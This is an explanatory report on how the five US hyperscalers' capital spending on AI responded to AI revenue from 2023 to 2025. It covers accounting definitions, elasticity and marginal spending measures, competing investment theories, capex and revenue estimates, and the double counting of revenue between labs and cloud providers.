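# How AI capital spending responded to AI revenue, 2023 to 2025

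## Spending, revenue and the feedback between them

Companies have to pay for most of the computing that artificial intelligence needs before anyone can sell what it produces. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, five American technology companies raised their capital spending from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). Sales of AI products also grew very fast in those years, though from a tiny base. It is hard to tell whether the sales drove the spending, because the companies that spend the most on computing are mostly not the ones that users pay for AI, and money moves between the two groups in both directions.

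### Who builds, who rents and who pays

The five companies are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they build and run the largest data centres. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave also own data centres and rent some of their capacity to the hyperscalers. Wachter and Wachter point out that a hyperscaler books this rent as an operating expense, so its capital spending doesn't include it.

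AI labs are companies whose main business is developing AI models. The two largest independent ones are OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both mostly rent their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google and Meta have in-house labs and mostly own their machines. The distinction between renting and owning is becoming less clear, because Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing includes plans for its own data centres (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

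Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped labs, including the ones inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half. Much of the rest serves Google's cloud customers or ranks posts and advertisements on Instagram. AI's contribution to Meta's advertising revenue is hard to measure, because when a better ranking model brings in more advertising, Meta reports the gain as advertising revenue without separating out how much came from AI.

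Some of those who ultimately pay for AI computing are chatbot subscribers, and some are advertisers who may not think of themselves as buying AI. A large share are firms that pay by usage. Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, of which about $13.1 billion came from business customers on consumption-based fees (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

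### Following one dollar

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs equaled 58% of its revenue, according to its stock market filing, as reported in Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Anthropic rents most of its computing, so most of that money goes to cloud companies.

The cloud company has to pay for electricity and staff, and it wants a profit, but suppose it spent the whole 58 cents on another data centre. A representative AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for IT equipment, according to a Brookings analysis that the engineering society IEEE ComSoc summarises in *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out*. At that split, about 40 cents of the subscriber's dollar would go to the makers of chips, servers and networking gear, and the other 18 cents to buildings and power.

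Chip makers have actually received far more. ARPU's *Where is the AI Money Actually Going?* reports an estimate by David Cahn, an investor at Sequoia Capital, that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, keeps about $1.20 for every dollar that AI labs earn from their applications. The figure is a rough one from an interview, and many of Nvidia's chips never serve a lab. Still, a supplier can take in more than its final customers pay only if money is entering the chain from another source.

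Some of the money for AI spending comes from outside AI revenue. Hyperscalers have profits from older products such as Windows licences and Instagram advertising, and labs raise money from investors. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later. About half of that spending in early 2025 therefore had to be funded by someone other than customers. Some of the funding came from cloud companies. Google and Amazon both sell computing to Anthropic and own shares in it, and under agreements of March and April 2026 Google bought about $10 billion more in shares and Amazon about $5 billion more. Part of what a lab pays its cloud company may therefore be money the cloud company invested in the lab.

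The hyperscaler pays for the chips first, then the lab rents them, and the subscriber pays last. This is also the reverse of the order in which a dollar seems to travel, from subscriber to chip maker. For the chip maker, the boom in AI revenue begins when the hyperscaler buys, since one company's spending is mechanically another's revenue, as Axios' *The great AI wealth transfer* (2026) puts it.

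"AI revenue" can therefore mean either the sales at every step added together or only what end customers pay. In the example, sales total $1.98 ($1.00 at the lab, $0.58 at the cloud company and $0.40 at the equipment makers), although the customer paid only $1.00. Counting only end customers' payments avoids this double counting but leaves out any gains in advertising. The labs also count their own revenue differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its share, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records that, for products Microsoft hosted, OpenAI's share was historically 20% and has been zero since April 2026. At the earlier rate, a dollar of customer spending could add a dollar to Anthropic's revenue but 20 cents to OpenAI's.

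### The measures

Five terms come up constantly in this subject. The numbers in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure (capex) | Money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment | A company buys $10 billion of servers this year: $10 billion of capex |
| Run rate | Revenue of a recent month or quarter, scaled up to a year | Sales of $1 billion in December: a run rate of $12 billion |
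| Backlog | Revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the company has not yet earned | A $50 billion contract with $5 billion delivered: a backlog of $45 billion |
| Spending elasticity | The percentage change in capex that goes with a 1% change in AI revenue | Revenue up 10%, capex up 4%: an elasticity of 0.4 |
| Marginal spending ratio | Extra dollars of capex for each extra dollar of AI revenue over the same period | Revenue up $10 billion, capex up $75 billion: a ratio of 7.5 |

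Capex reduces a company's cash immediately but its profits only gradually, because the company spreads the cost over the life of the asset as depreciation. This is how all five hyperscalers could spend so much and, as Epoch AI notes, stay profitable. Their reported capex figures differ in how they treat finance leases. A finance lease works like buying an asset on credit, committing the company to years of payments but taking little cash at signing. Microsoft includes new finance leases in its capex, Meta adds only the principal it repays on them, and Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle report just the cash they paid for property and equipment.

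Run rates exceed booked revenue whenever sales are growing, and in AI the gap is large. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to You and Bye. Yet in December 2025 the company's optimistic projection of revenue for the whole year was $4.5 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. On these figures, dividing a year of capex by the December run rate gives half the ratio that dividing by booked revenue does.

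The last two measures, the marginal spending ratio and the elasticity, can give opposite impressions of how strongly spending responded to revenue. If capex rises from $150 billion to $225 billion while AI revenue rises from $5 billion to $15 billion, the marginal spending ratio is 75 divided by 10, or 7.5, which suggests a very strong response. The elasticity is better calculated with logarithms when changes are this large, because ordinary percentages differ depending on whether they are based on the starting or the ending value. Capex grew by a factor of 1.5 and revenue by a factor of 3, so the elasticity is ln 1.5 / ln 3, or about 0.37, which suggests a weak response. Both numbers are correct, and they differ this much because revenue started from a base one thirtieth the size of capex.

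The elasticity also depends on how baseline spending is treated, meaning the capex that companies would have made without the AI boom, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. If $140 billion of the spending in the example is baseline in both years, AI capex rises from $10 billion to $85 billion, and the elasticity is about 1.9 instead of 0.37. The marginal ratio stays at 7.5 because subtracting the same baseline from both years doesn't change the increase in capex. Wachter and Wachter treat the whole $155 billion of 2022 capex as pre-boom AI investment, but acknowledge that some of it was not for AI.

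Neither measure shows causation. An elasticity of 1.9 would fit equally well whether AI sales led companies to spend or their spending led to the sales.

### Four explanations for the spending

The oldest theory of how investment responds to revenue is the accelerator. A firm needs a certain stock of equipment to produce a certain amount of output, so when demand grows it buys more equipment. *Investment, Output, and the Cost of Capital* (Shapiro, 1986) starts from the observation that business investment moves strongly with output over the business cycle but barely with the cost of capital, which seems to favour the accelerator. In this theory, investment depends on how much revenue *grows*, not on how high it is. Suppose each dollar of yearly AI revenue needs four dollars of computing equipment, and a company's revenue over four years is $10 billion, $20 billion, $30 billion and $35 billion.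 Leaving aside the replacement of old machines, the company invests $40 billion in the second year and again in the third, then halves its investment to $20 billion in the fourth, even though revenue is still rising.

If spending follows AI revenue already earned, capex should come after revenue, and it should fall when revenue growth slows, even if revenue is still rising. The fall may be delayed because firms tend to finish projects they have started, as Economics Help's *The Accelerator Effect* mentions. Shortages also make the test harder to interpret, because when customers are waiting for computing, each new data centre lets a lab sell more, and revenue follows capex. Early in 2026, the industry still could not buy enough computing to meet demand, even with hyperscalers heading for nearly $700 billion of AI capex that year, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

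Signed contracts could also lead hyperscalers to build, because customers have promised to pay. If so, capex should rise after big signings and before the revenue arrives, and the companies with the largest backlogs should raise it most. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it. Other deals are less binding. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX, are worth up to $120.5 billion, but Zinner notes that after early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

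A firm contract from a lab may give a cloud company good reason to build, but it doesn't explain why the lab signed. Kahn reported that Anthropic's own backlog was about $10.8 billion in June 2026. Many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice, so the lab is still betting on sales it has not made. Contracts with outside customers can hardly explain Meta's spending either, because in 2025 Meta used its chips for its own feeds and models.

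The next candidate explanation is profit from other businesses. Search advertising and office software generate a lot of cash, and companies with cash on hand may invest it more readily than companies that have to borrow. If this explanation is right, capex should track operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. It should rise most at the companies with the most profitable older products, and a bad year for advertising should reduce AI spending even if AI itself is selling well. Once capex reaches the level of cash flow, it should also stop growing faster than cash flow. This last prediction is a fairly sharp test, because Epoch AI estimates that capex at the five hyperscalers has been growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. But ample cash mostly explains why a company can spend, not why it chose data centres over, for example, buying back its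 own shares.

The remaining possibility is that companies build now because they believe AI will earn far more later. In the model Wachter and Wachter use, a higher probability of a jump in AI productivity raises the amount of capital a firm wants today, before the jump has happened. Economists often look for such beliefs in Tobin's q, the market value of a company's capital divided by its replacement cost. Econbrowser's *q-theory in a Time of AI* says that the measure was a staple of investment models in the 1980s but is now almost absent from discussions of capital spending. If expectations drive capital spending, it should run ahead of revenue and move with share prices and forecasts. It could also fall sharply in a year of excellent sales if people lowered their expectations for later years.

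In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* describes how lenders put together nearly $50 billion of debt for the buildout, much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply in early 2026. Past revenue could not have justified a plan of that size on its own, but it may well have shaped the lenders' expectations. The explanations for capital spending are hard to tell apart mainly because people base their expectations partly on recent sales and sign contracts because of those expectations, while other profits may pay for the building either way. The clearest evidence comes from cases where the explanations imply different levels of spending, such as a period when capital spending rose before AI revenue amounted to much, or a company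 that kept building after its cash ran short.

### Why the size of the response matters

Economists who model AI care how spending responds to revenue because that spending can raise revenue in turn. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, part of the economy's output is reinvested in AI development, which then raises output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has a similar loop and notes that it can represent either the whole economy or the revenue of a single AI firm. You and Bye describe the loop as "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI". Suppose 10% more revenue leads companies to buy 5% more computing, and 5% more computing brings in 5% more revenue. An initial gain of 10% then leads to further gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to roughly double the initial gain. If companies instead bought 10% more computing, and this brought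 in 10% more revenue, each round would be as large as the last. With any stronger response, the rounds would grow. The response of spending to revenue therefore helps determine whether growth slows, holds steady or accelerates, and a modest error in it can move a forecast from one of these outcomes to another. Modeling this loop requires an estimate of the spending that revenue causes. If hyperscalers build on expectations, an extra dollar of AI revenue adds to computing only to the extent that it changes those expectations, so an elasticity calculated directly from the boom years could be badly wrong about the effect of the next dollar.

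## How much the large technology companies spent, 2022 to 2025

Published totals for the five hyperscalers' capital spending in 2025 range from $381 billion to nearly $500 billion. Differences in accounting years and in how leases are treated explain nearly all of the gap. The amount spent on AI is much harder to work out because none of the companies reports it.

### Epoch AI's quarterly series

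Epoch AI takes its figures from the quarterly and annual reports that the five companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies attach a standard machine-readable tag to each number in these reports, so a program can extract the same item from all of them. For every quarter from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI adds the cash each company paid for property and equipment to the value of the assets the company obtained under new finance leases. It doesn't use the capex figures that executives quote on earnings calls, because each company defines capex differently.

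Leases are harder to track than cash spending. Microsoft and Amazon tag new finance leases directly. Alphabet has no such tag before 2024, but its lease costs until then were too small to matter. Epoch AI infers Meta's new leases from changes in the stock of leased assets, and reconstructs Oracle's from the leased assets on the balance sheet and their depreciation. It warns that these workarounds may miss some leases.

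Some reports give only a year-to-date total, so Epoch AI subtracts the previous total to get the quarter's figure. For the last quarter, it subtracts the first three quarters from the annual figure. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, but its quarters match calendar quarters. Oracle's year ends in May, so Epoch AI assigns each Oracle quarter to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. For example, September to November 2025 counts as the fourth quarter of 2025.

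The last step is to fit an exponential curve, which assumes that capex grew by the same percentage every quarter. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln C = a + bt, where C is capex and t counts the quarters. Ordinary least squares gives the values of a and b that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the line and the data, and the annual growth rate is e^(4b) − 1. For the eleven quarters from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, the estimated growth rate is 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. At that rate, capex grows about 14.5% a quarter and doubles roughly every 15 months.

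The interval reflects only how closely the eleven quarters follow a straight line. It doesn't include uncertainty from errors in the lease estimates or from the choice of starting date. The fit starts just after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when capex had been flat for a year. Based on the calendar-year totals in the next table, capex grew about 67% a year from 2023 to 2025, but only about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025.

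Leases affect the level of spending more than its growth rate, since Epoch AI estimates that cash spending alone grew about 70% a year. Spending by a wider group of companies grew at a similar pace. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) covers 20 cloud and internet firms, whose capex in the second quarter of 2025 was 72% higher than a year earlier.

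### Why the annual totals disagree

Wachter and Wachter use annual figures to infer how large a jump in AI productivity would justify the spending. The first six rows below show their figures, in billions of dollars. The last three rows put Microsoft and Oracle on calendar years, or close to them, and add Microsoft's finance leases.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 |
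| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 |
| Microsoft, years to June | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 |
| Oracle, years to May | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 |
| **Wachter and Wachter's total** | **155** | **150** | **226** | **381** |
| Microsoft, calendar years, with finance leases | 29 | 41 | 76 | 118 |
| Oracle, near-calendar years | 7 | 7 | 11 | 35 |
| **Calendar-year total** | **162** | **161** | **262** | **448** |

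Microsoft accounts for most of the difference. The $65 billion in the original table is what it spent between July 2024 and June 2025. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q2* gives cash spending of $30.7 billion for the second half of 2024 and $49.3 billion for the second half of 2025. Replacing the first amount with the second gives $83 billion for calendar 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, an annual review of cloud companies' capex, includes about $29 billion of finance leases and gives a total of $118 billion. The remaining $6 billion or so is probably equipment that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for, which Microsoft counts as capex. The calendar-year figures for 2022 to 2024 are calculated from the growth rates in the same review.

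The lower Microsoft figures seem to leave out finance leases entirely, although Wachter and Wachter describe the company's cash line as already including some. For the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $37.5 billion, and listed $29.9 billion of cash payments and $6.7 billion of finance leases separately. The $29.9 billion matches the line in its cash flow statement.

Oracle adds another $14 billion, because Epoch AI puts its capex at about $35 billion for the four quarters to November 2025, against $21 billion in the financial year that ended in May. Oracle spent about $8.5 billion and $12 billion in the last two of those quarters (Fortune, 2025), nearly as much in total as in the whole of that financial year. The calendar figures also remove an oddity in the original table, where Oracle's spending jumps in 2023 and then falls.

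Together these corrections raise the 2025 total from $381 billion to $448 billion. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts the 2025 total at nearly half a trillion dollars and extends the trend to $770 billion for 2026. Dividing the 2026 figure by 1.72 also gives $448 billion for 2025. The exact match is a coincidence, because the total in the table includes some unpaid equipment and leaves out new leases at the other four companies, but the two figures clearly measure much the same spending. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $159 billion for 2022, $154 billion for 2023, $241 billion for 2024 and $416 billion for 2025. The 2025 figure is close to the $411 billion that the five companies paid in cash that year, with leases left out and Microsoft and Oracle moved to calendar years.

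Other differences in definition are small. Meta counts lease repayments, which came to $2.5 billion in 2025. Amazon publishes a second figure, net of sale proceeds and incentives, which was $3.5 billion lower that year.

Fiscal years distort timing as well as totals. The midpoint of Microsoft's 2025 fiscal year was the start of January 2025, six months before the midpoint of calendar 2025, and Oracle's was seven months before. If Microsoft's capex and AI revenue rose exactly in step, a table pairing fiscal-year capex with calendar-year revenue would make capex seem to trail revenue by six months, as if Microsoft spent in response to sales. A shift that long could create a false lag or hide a real lead in Microsoft's figures. For the five companies together, the shift averages only about six weeks, since the other three use calendar years and did most of the spending. Finance leases blur the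 timing further, because the full value of a leased data centre enters the series in a single quarter, however long construction took.

### How much of it was for AI

Company accounts don't show AI spending separately, because they sort spending by type of asset and the same types serve AI and everything else. Microsoft said that about two thirds of its capital spending in the last quarter of 2025 went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and ordinary processors. It was dividing the new capacity between cloud customers, its own AI products and its research teams, and also replacing worn-out servers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) notes that national statistics also count AI within broad categories, such as IT equipment and software.

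One way to estimate AI capex is to subtract a baseline from total capex. In 2023 Amazon and Meta cut their capex while Microsoft raised its own by 45%, so the flat total hides the start of the AI buildout. Adding up each company's lower figure from 2022 and 2023 gives a baseline that at least partly avoids this problem. On calendar-year figures, the baseline is $148 billion, which leaves $13 billion of AI capex in 2023, $114 billion in 2024 and $300 billion in 2025.

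Amazon attributed the $50.7 billion rise in its net purchases in 2025 primarily to AI, which supports treating the increase in spending as AI spending. But ordinary spending may also have grown. Amazon's additions to property and equipment outside its cloud division, AWS, rose from $23.5 billion in 2023 to $45.9 billion in 2025. Some of that may be AI computing for the retail business, but a lot of it must be warehouses and similar facilities. According to Platformonomics, Google had also put off its usual replacement of old equipment before the boom, so part of its later increase may have been catching up. If the baseline had grown 10% a year after 2023, estimated AI capex in 2025 would be $269 billion instead of $300 billion. The estimate also leaves out money that companies diverted from ordinary servers to AI servers, since this raises AI spending without raising the total.

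Chip purchases offer a check that doesn't depend on a baseline. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers make up about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses this and analysts' estimates to attribute about 48% of that revenue in 2024 to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google, and roughly another 5% to Oracle. It puts the five companies' combined share at a little over 55% for 2025. It also estimates that purchases from Nvidia reached about 30% of capex at both Microsoft and Meta in 2024.

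These shares imply rough dollar amounts. Thirty per cent of Microsoft's $76 billion is about $23 billion. That was some 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024, so those sales totalled about $109 billion, of which the five companies bought about $58 billion. For 2025, Epoch AI equates $10 billion of chips with about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. That implies revenue of about $200 billion, of which the five would have bought about $110 billion. The 2023 estimate is less certain. Nvidia sold a little over a million GPUs, and if half went to the hyperscalers at an assumed $30,000 each, they spent about $15 billion.

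Besides chips, AI capex covers buildings, power and the rest of the server. IT equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus, so if Nvidia supplied all of it, AI capex would be 1.5 times what the companies paid Nvidia. That gives $23 billion, $87 billion and $165 billion for the three years. These figures are almost certainly too low, because other firms supply memory and processors, and Google and Amazon also use chips of their own design. Google alone spent $12 billion to $13 billion on its TPU chips in 2025. A reasonable assumption is that Nvidia's products were half of all AI capex, which would raise the estimates to $30 billion, $116 billion and $220 billion. The 2024 estimate is then almost the same as with the baseline method, but the 2025 estimate is $80 billion lower.

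Spending on buildings helps to explain the gap. In the year to June 2025, the original cost of Microsoft's buildings rose by $44 billion and that of its computer equipment and software by $39 billion, according to Microsoft (2025). A finished AI campus would have far more invested in equipment than in buildings. The equipment increase understates purchases because retired computers are removed from the total, but the pattern still suggests that Microsoft was putting up buildings for chips it would buy later. An estimate based on chips would miss the spending on those buildings until the chips arrived.

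Based on figures in Amazon (2026), the company's servers and networking equipment rose by $59 billion during 2025, its land and buildings by $32 billion, and its unfinished construction by $25 billion. These categories are not very useful for separating AI from other computing. Counting only servers would leave out every AI building, but adding all the buildings would include warehouses.

Industry analysts tend to put AI's share of capex higher. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) cites roughly 75% for 2026, and the share was presumably lower in earlier years. The market research firm Dell'Oro counts all data-centre capex and finds more than $340 billion at the four largest US cloud providers in 2025, according to Lightwave's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*. That total might serve as a loose ceiling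 on AI spending, since it includes ordinary cloud computing and its $125 billion for Amazon is well above the $96.5 billion Amazon recorded for AWS.

### What the five-company total leaves out

Most of the omissions make the total too low. Epoch AI excludes operating leases, under which a company rents a building or machine without treating it as a purchase. Amazon took on $14.1 billion of assets this way in 2023 and $19.9 billion in 2025, though these include property for its shops and warehouses. Because these leases grew more slowly than Amazon's capex, leaving them out understates spending but slightly overstates its growth. Amazon's cash figures also exclude equipment it had received but not yet paid for, an amount that rose by $10.2 billion in 2025.

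Some of the data centres that technology companies use legally belong to other companies, so capex can leave them out. Meta owns only 20% of the company that holds its $27 billion Hyperion project in Louisiana, and Platformonomics notes that Meta will book its payments for using the site as operating costs. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle buys the computers, while the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the site at least in part. Oracle's capex therefore includes the computers but not the building. Under some of its later contracts, Oracle's capex also excludes the computers, because the customer supplies the chips or pays for them in advance. Wachter and Wachter estimate that at the peak of these projects, the computing in Oracle's data centres will be worth 1.3 to 2 times what its capex suggests.

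Specialist cloud companies and private builders are a larger omission. CoreWeave's capex rose from $3.4 billion in 2023 to $21.5 billion in 2025, including equipment that its suppliers financed. Capex at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rose from $0.5 billion to $12.7 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimate that these two companies and three smaller ones, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda, together spent about $4 billion in 2023, $17 billion in 2024 and $41 billion in 2025, although the figures for Crusoe and Lambda rest on press reports. Adding all five would raise the 2025 total by 9% and make growth look faster, because they spent little in 2023.

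But the five hyperscalers' capex probably overstates the growth of worldwide AI investment, because their stock of chips was growing faster than everybody else's combined. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 63% of AI computing capacity in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

The total overstates AI capital spending, mainly because it includes spending on other things, such as warehouses and Amazon's satellites. Some data centres could also in principle appear in two companies' accounts, because Oracle supplies cloud capacity to Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft.

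### A range for AI capex

The table below gives three series for AI-related capex. The central series averages the baseline and chip estimates, because the baseline estimate probably overstates AI spending in 2025 and understates it in 2023, while the chip estimate leaves out buildings that don't yet have their chips. The high series assumes that a fifth of the baseline was always AI spending, which raises the five companies' AI share in 2025 to 74%. It also includes the specialist and private builders. The low and central series treat all 2022 spending as pre-boom, so their percentage growth can only be calculated from 2023.

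The low series grew almost thirteenfold between 2023 and 2025, compared with about twelvefold for the central series and about eightfold for the high series, so it gives the highest elasticity of spending with respect to revenue. The high series gives the highest marginal spending ratio because it added the most dollars. Total capex grew less than threefold over the same two years.

| AI-related capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Calculation |
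|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 13 | 87 | 165 | The lower of the baseline estimate and 1.5 times purchases from Nvidia |
| Central | 0 | 22 | 115 | 260 | Average of the baseline estimate and twice purchases from Nvidia |
| High | 30 | 47 | 161 | 371 | Calendar-year total minus four fifths of the baseline, plus specialist and private builders; for 2022, one fifth of the baseline |

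## How much revenue AI brought in, 2023 to 2025

End customers paid roughly $60 billion for generative AI in 2025, up from about $18 billion in 2024 and less than $3 billion in 2023. The 2025 figure is less than a quarter of the $260 billion central estimate for that year's AI capital spending. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have proper accounts, make up about 30% of the $60 billion. Most of the rest is an estimate, because the large technology companies publish very little about their AI sales.

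### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Garfinkle's *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (2026). The figures come from audited accounts that leaked in June 2026. The Financial Times verified the documents, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

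Anthropic's booked revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, so it was about $0.4 billion in 2024. Reuters took these numbers from a draft of the company's listing prospectus, which *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) summarises. A US listing prospectus has to contain audited annual accounts, so the Anthropic figures should be about as reliable as OpenAI's. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, so about three quarters of the year's revenue came in the second half.

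Run rates are available for more dates than booked revenue, and they can be converted into it. If revenue grows by a constant percentage, its rate at time t is R₀e^(gt), where R₀ is the run rate at the start of the year and g is the growth rate. Adding this up over the year gives booked revenue of (R₁ − R₀) / ln(R₁/R₀), where R₁ is the run rate at the end. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), gives run rates of $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. For 2024 the formula gives (6 − 2) / ln(6/2), or $3.6 billion, close to the audited $3.7 billion.

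The formula also works for Anthropic in 2024. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the run rate at $87 million that January and $1 billion in December, which implies $0.37 billion of revenue. For 2025 the formula gives $3.6 billion, a fifth too low, because Anthropic grew faster early in the year, tripling its run rate to $3 billion by about May.

The same approach gives an estimate of about $0.7 billion for OpenAI's 2023 revenue. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024*, OpenAI's run rate grew at 13.8 times a year between March and December 2023. The estimate assumes that the run rate grew at that pace all year and ended at $2 billion. Anthropic's 2023 revenue must have been below $0.1 billion.

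Run rates are somewhat imprecise. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of revenue by 13 (Evans 2026), so one unusually good month raises the figure. Press reports can also differ from company statements. RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue* repeats a report of $21.4 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2025, while the company said only "$20B+". Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of such reports, warns that no single entry is completely reliable.

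### What the cloud companies disclose

Microsoft told investors that its AI business was running at $13 billion a year in the last quarter of 2024. That was up by more than 150% in a year, so the run rate at the end of 2023 was about $5 billion. By early 2026, Microsoft's AI run rate was $37 billion and that of Amazon's AWS was $15 billion. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) collected these and other disclosures from 68 companies. Auditors don't check the figures executives give on earnings calls, although a false figure would carry legal liability.

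If Microsoft's AI sales grew steadily between the two disclosures, the run rate was about $30 billion at the end of 2025, and the company booked roughly $9 billion in 2024 and $22 billion in 2025. Amazon disclosed only one figure, the $15 billion run rate. SiliconANGLE's *Cloud Quarterly* (2025) estimated AWS's AI sales at about $2 billion in the second quarter of 2025. If sales grew steadily from there to the $15 billion run rate, they totaled around $9 billion for all of 2025.

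Alphabet has not given a dollar figure for Google Cloud's AI revenue. In the second quarter of 2025 it reported cloud revenue of $13.6 billion, up 32%, and a cloud backlog of $106 billion, but both include ordinary storage and computing. SiliconANGLE put the AI part at about $0.6 billion, which would be less than 5% of Google Cloud's revenue.

The three companies' AI sales in 2025 total about $34 billion by these calculations. SiliconANGLE's estimate for the year was $25 billion. Most of the difference comes from Microsoft, whose figure presumably includes assistants such as Copilot as well as AI services sold through its cloud, Azure.

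| $ billions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, booked | 0.7 | 3.7 | 13.1 | Audited, leaked to the press; 2023 calculated |
| OpenAI, year-end run rate | 2 | 6 | 20+ | Company-stated |
| Anthropic, booked | under 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.6 | Listing prospectus, reported by the press; 2023 inferred |
| Anthropic, year-end run rate | 0.09 | 1 | 9 | Company-stated for 2025; press and analysts before |
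| Microsoft AI, year-end run rate | 5 | 13 | 30 | Company-stated for 2024; other years calculated |
| AWS AI, year-end run rate | – | – | 12 | Calculated from an analysts' estimate and a company statement |
| Google Cloud AI, mid-year run rate | – | – | 2.4 | Analysts' estimate |

### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding up the rows of that table would count some revenue twice, because the labs pass much of their revenue on to the cloud companies. If a user pays a lab $100 and the lab pays a cloud company $60 for computing, the two companies together report $160 of AI revenue from the user's $100. Subtracting what each company pays to the next removes the double count, leaving $40 at the lab and $60 at the cloud company.

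Adding up companies' AI sales overstates revenue more when the money passes through more companies. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives an example from the research firm Exponential View. A programmer pays $100 to Cursor, a coding application, which passes about $60 to a lab, which passes about $30 to a cloud company. Adding the three companies' sales gives $190. This may matter especially for Anthropic. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue. The prospectus coverage doesn't name them. If they make applications, about $1 billion of Anthropic's revenue is already counted in what their own customers paid them.

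Revenue figures also overlap when one company resells another's AI. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Nolan reports, and Anthropic records the full price as revenue. If the marketplace's owner also counts the sale as its own AI revenue, the sale is counted twice. Dubach estimates that, in early 2026, about $11 billion of Microsoft's $37 billion run rate also appeared in OpenAI's revenue, and about $7 billion of AWS's $15 billion in Anthropic's. His estimates are rough because he had to assume that all the companies account for resale in the same way.

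Subtraction also can't correct for investors' money in a cloud company's own revenue figure. Suppose the lab in the example raises $50 from investors and spends that on computing as well. The cloud company now reports $110 of AI revenue, more than the $100 that users paid. Subtracting the lab's $110 computing bill from its $100 of sales leaves -$10, and adding the cloud company's $110 still gives the correct total of $100. But someone who looked only at the cloud company's revenue couldn't tell that $50 of it came from investors rather than users.

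This happened on a large scale in 2025. Microsoft billed OpenAI $17 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Spent $34 Billion in 2025 Against $13 Billion in Revenue* (2026), and Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure. Even if the two labs had put all their revenue toward these bills, they would have been $6.7 billion short. That shortfall equals about a fifth of the three cloud companies' estimated AI sales.

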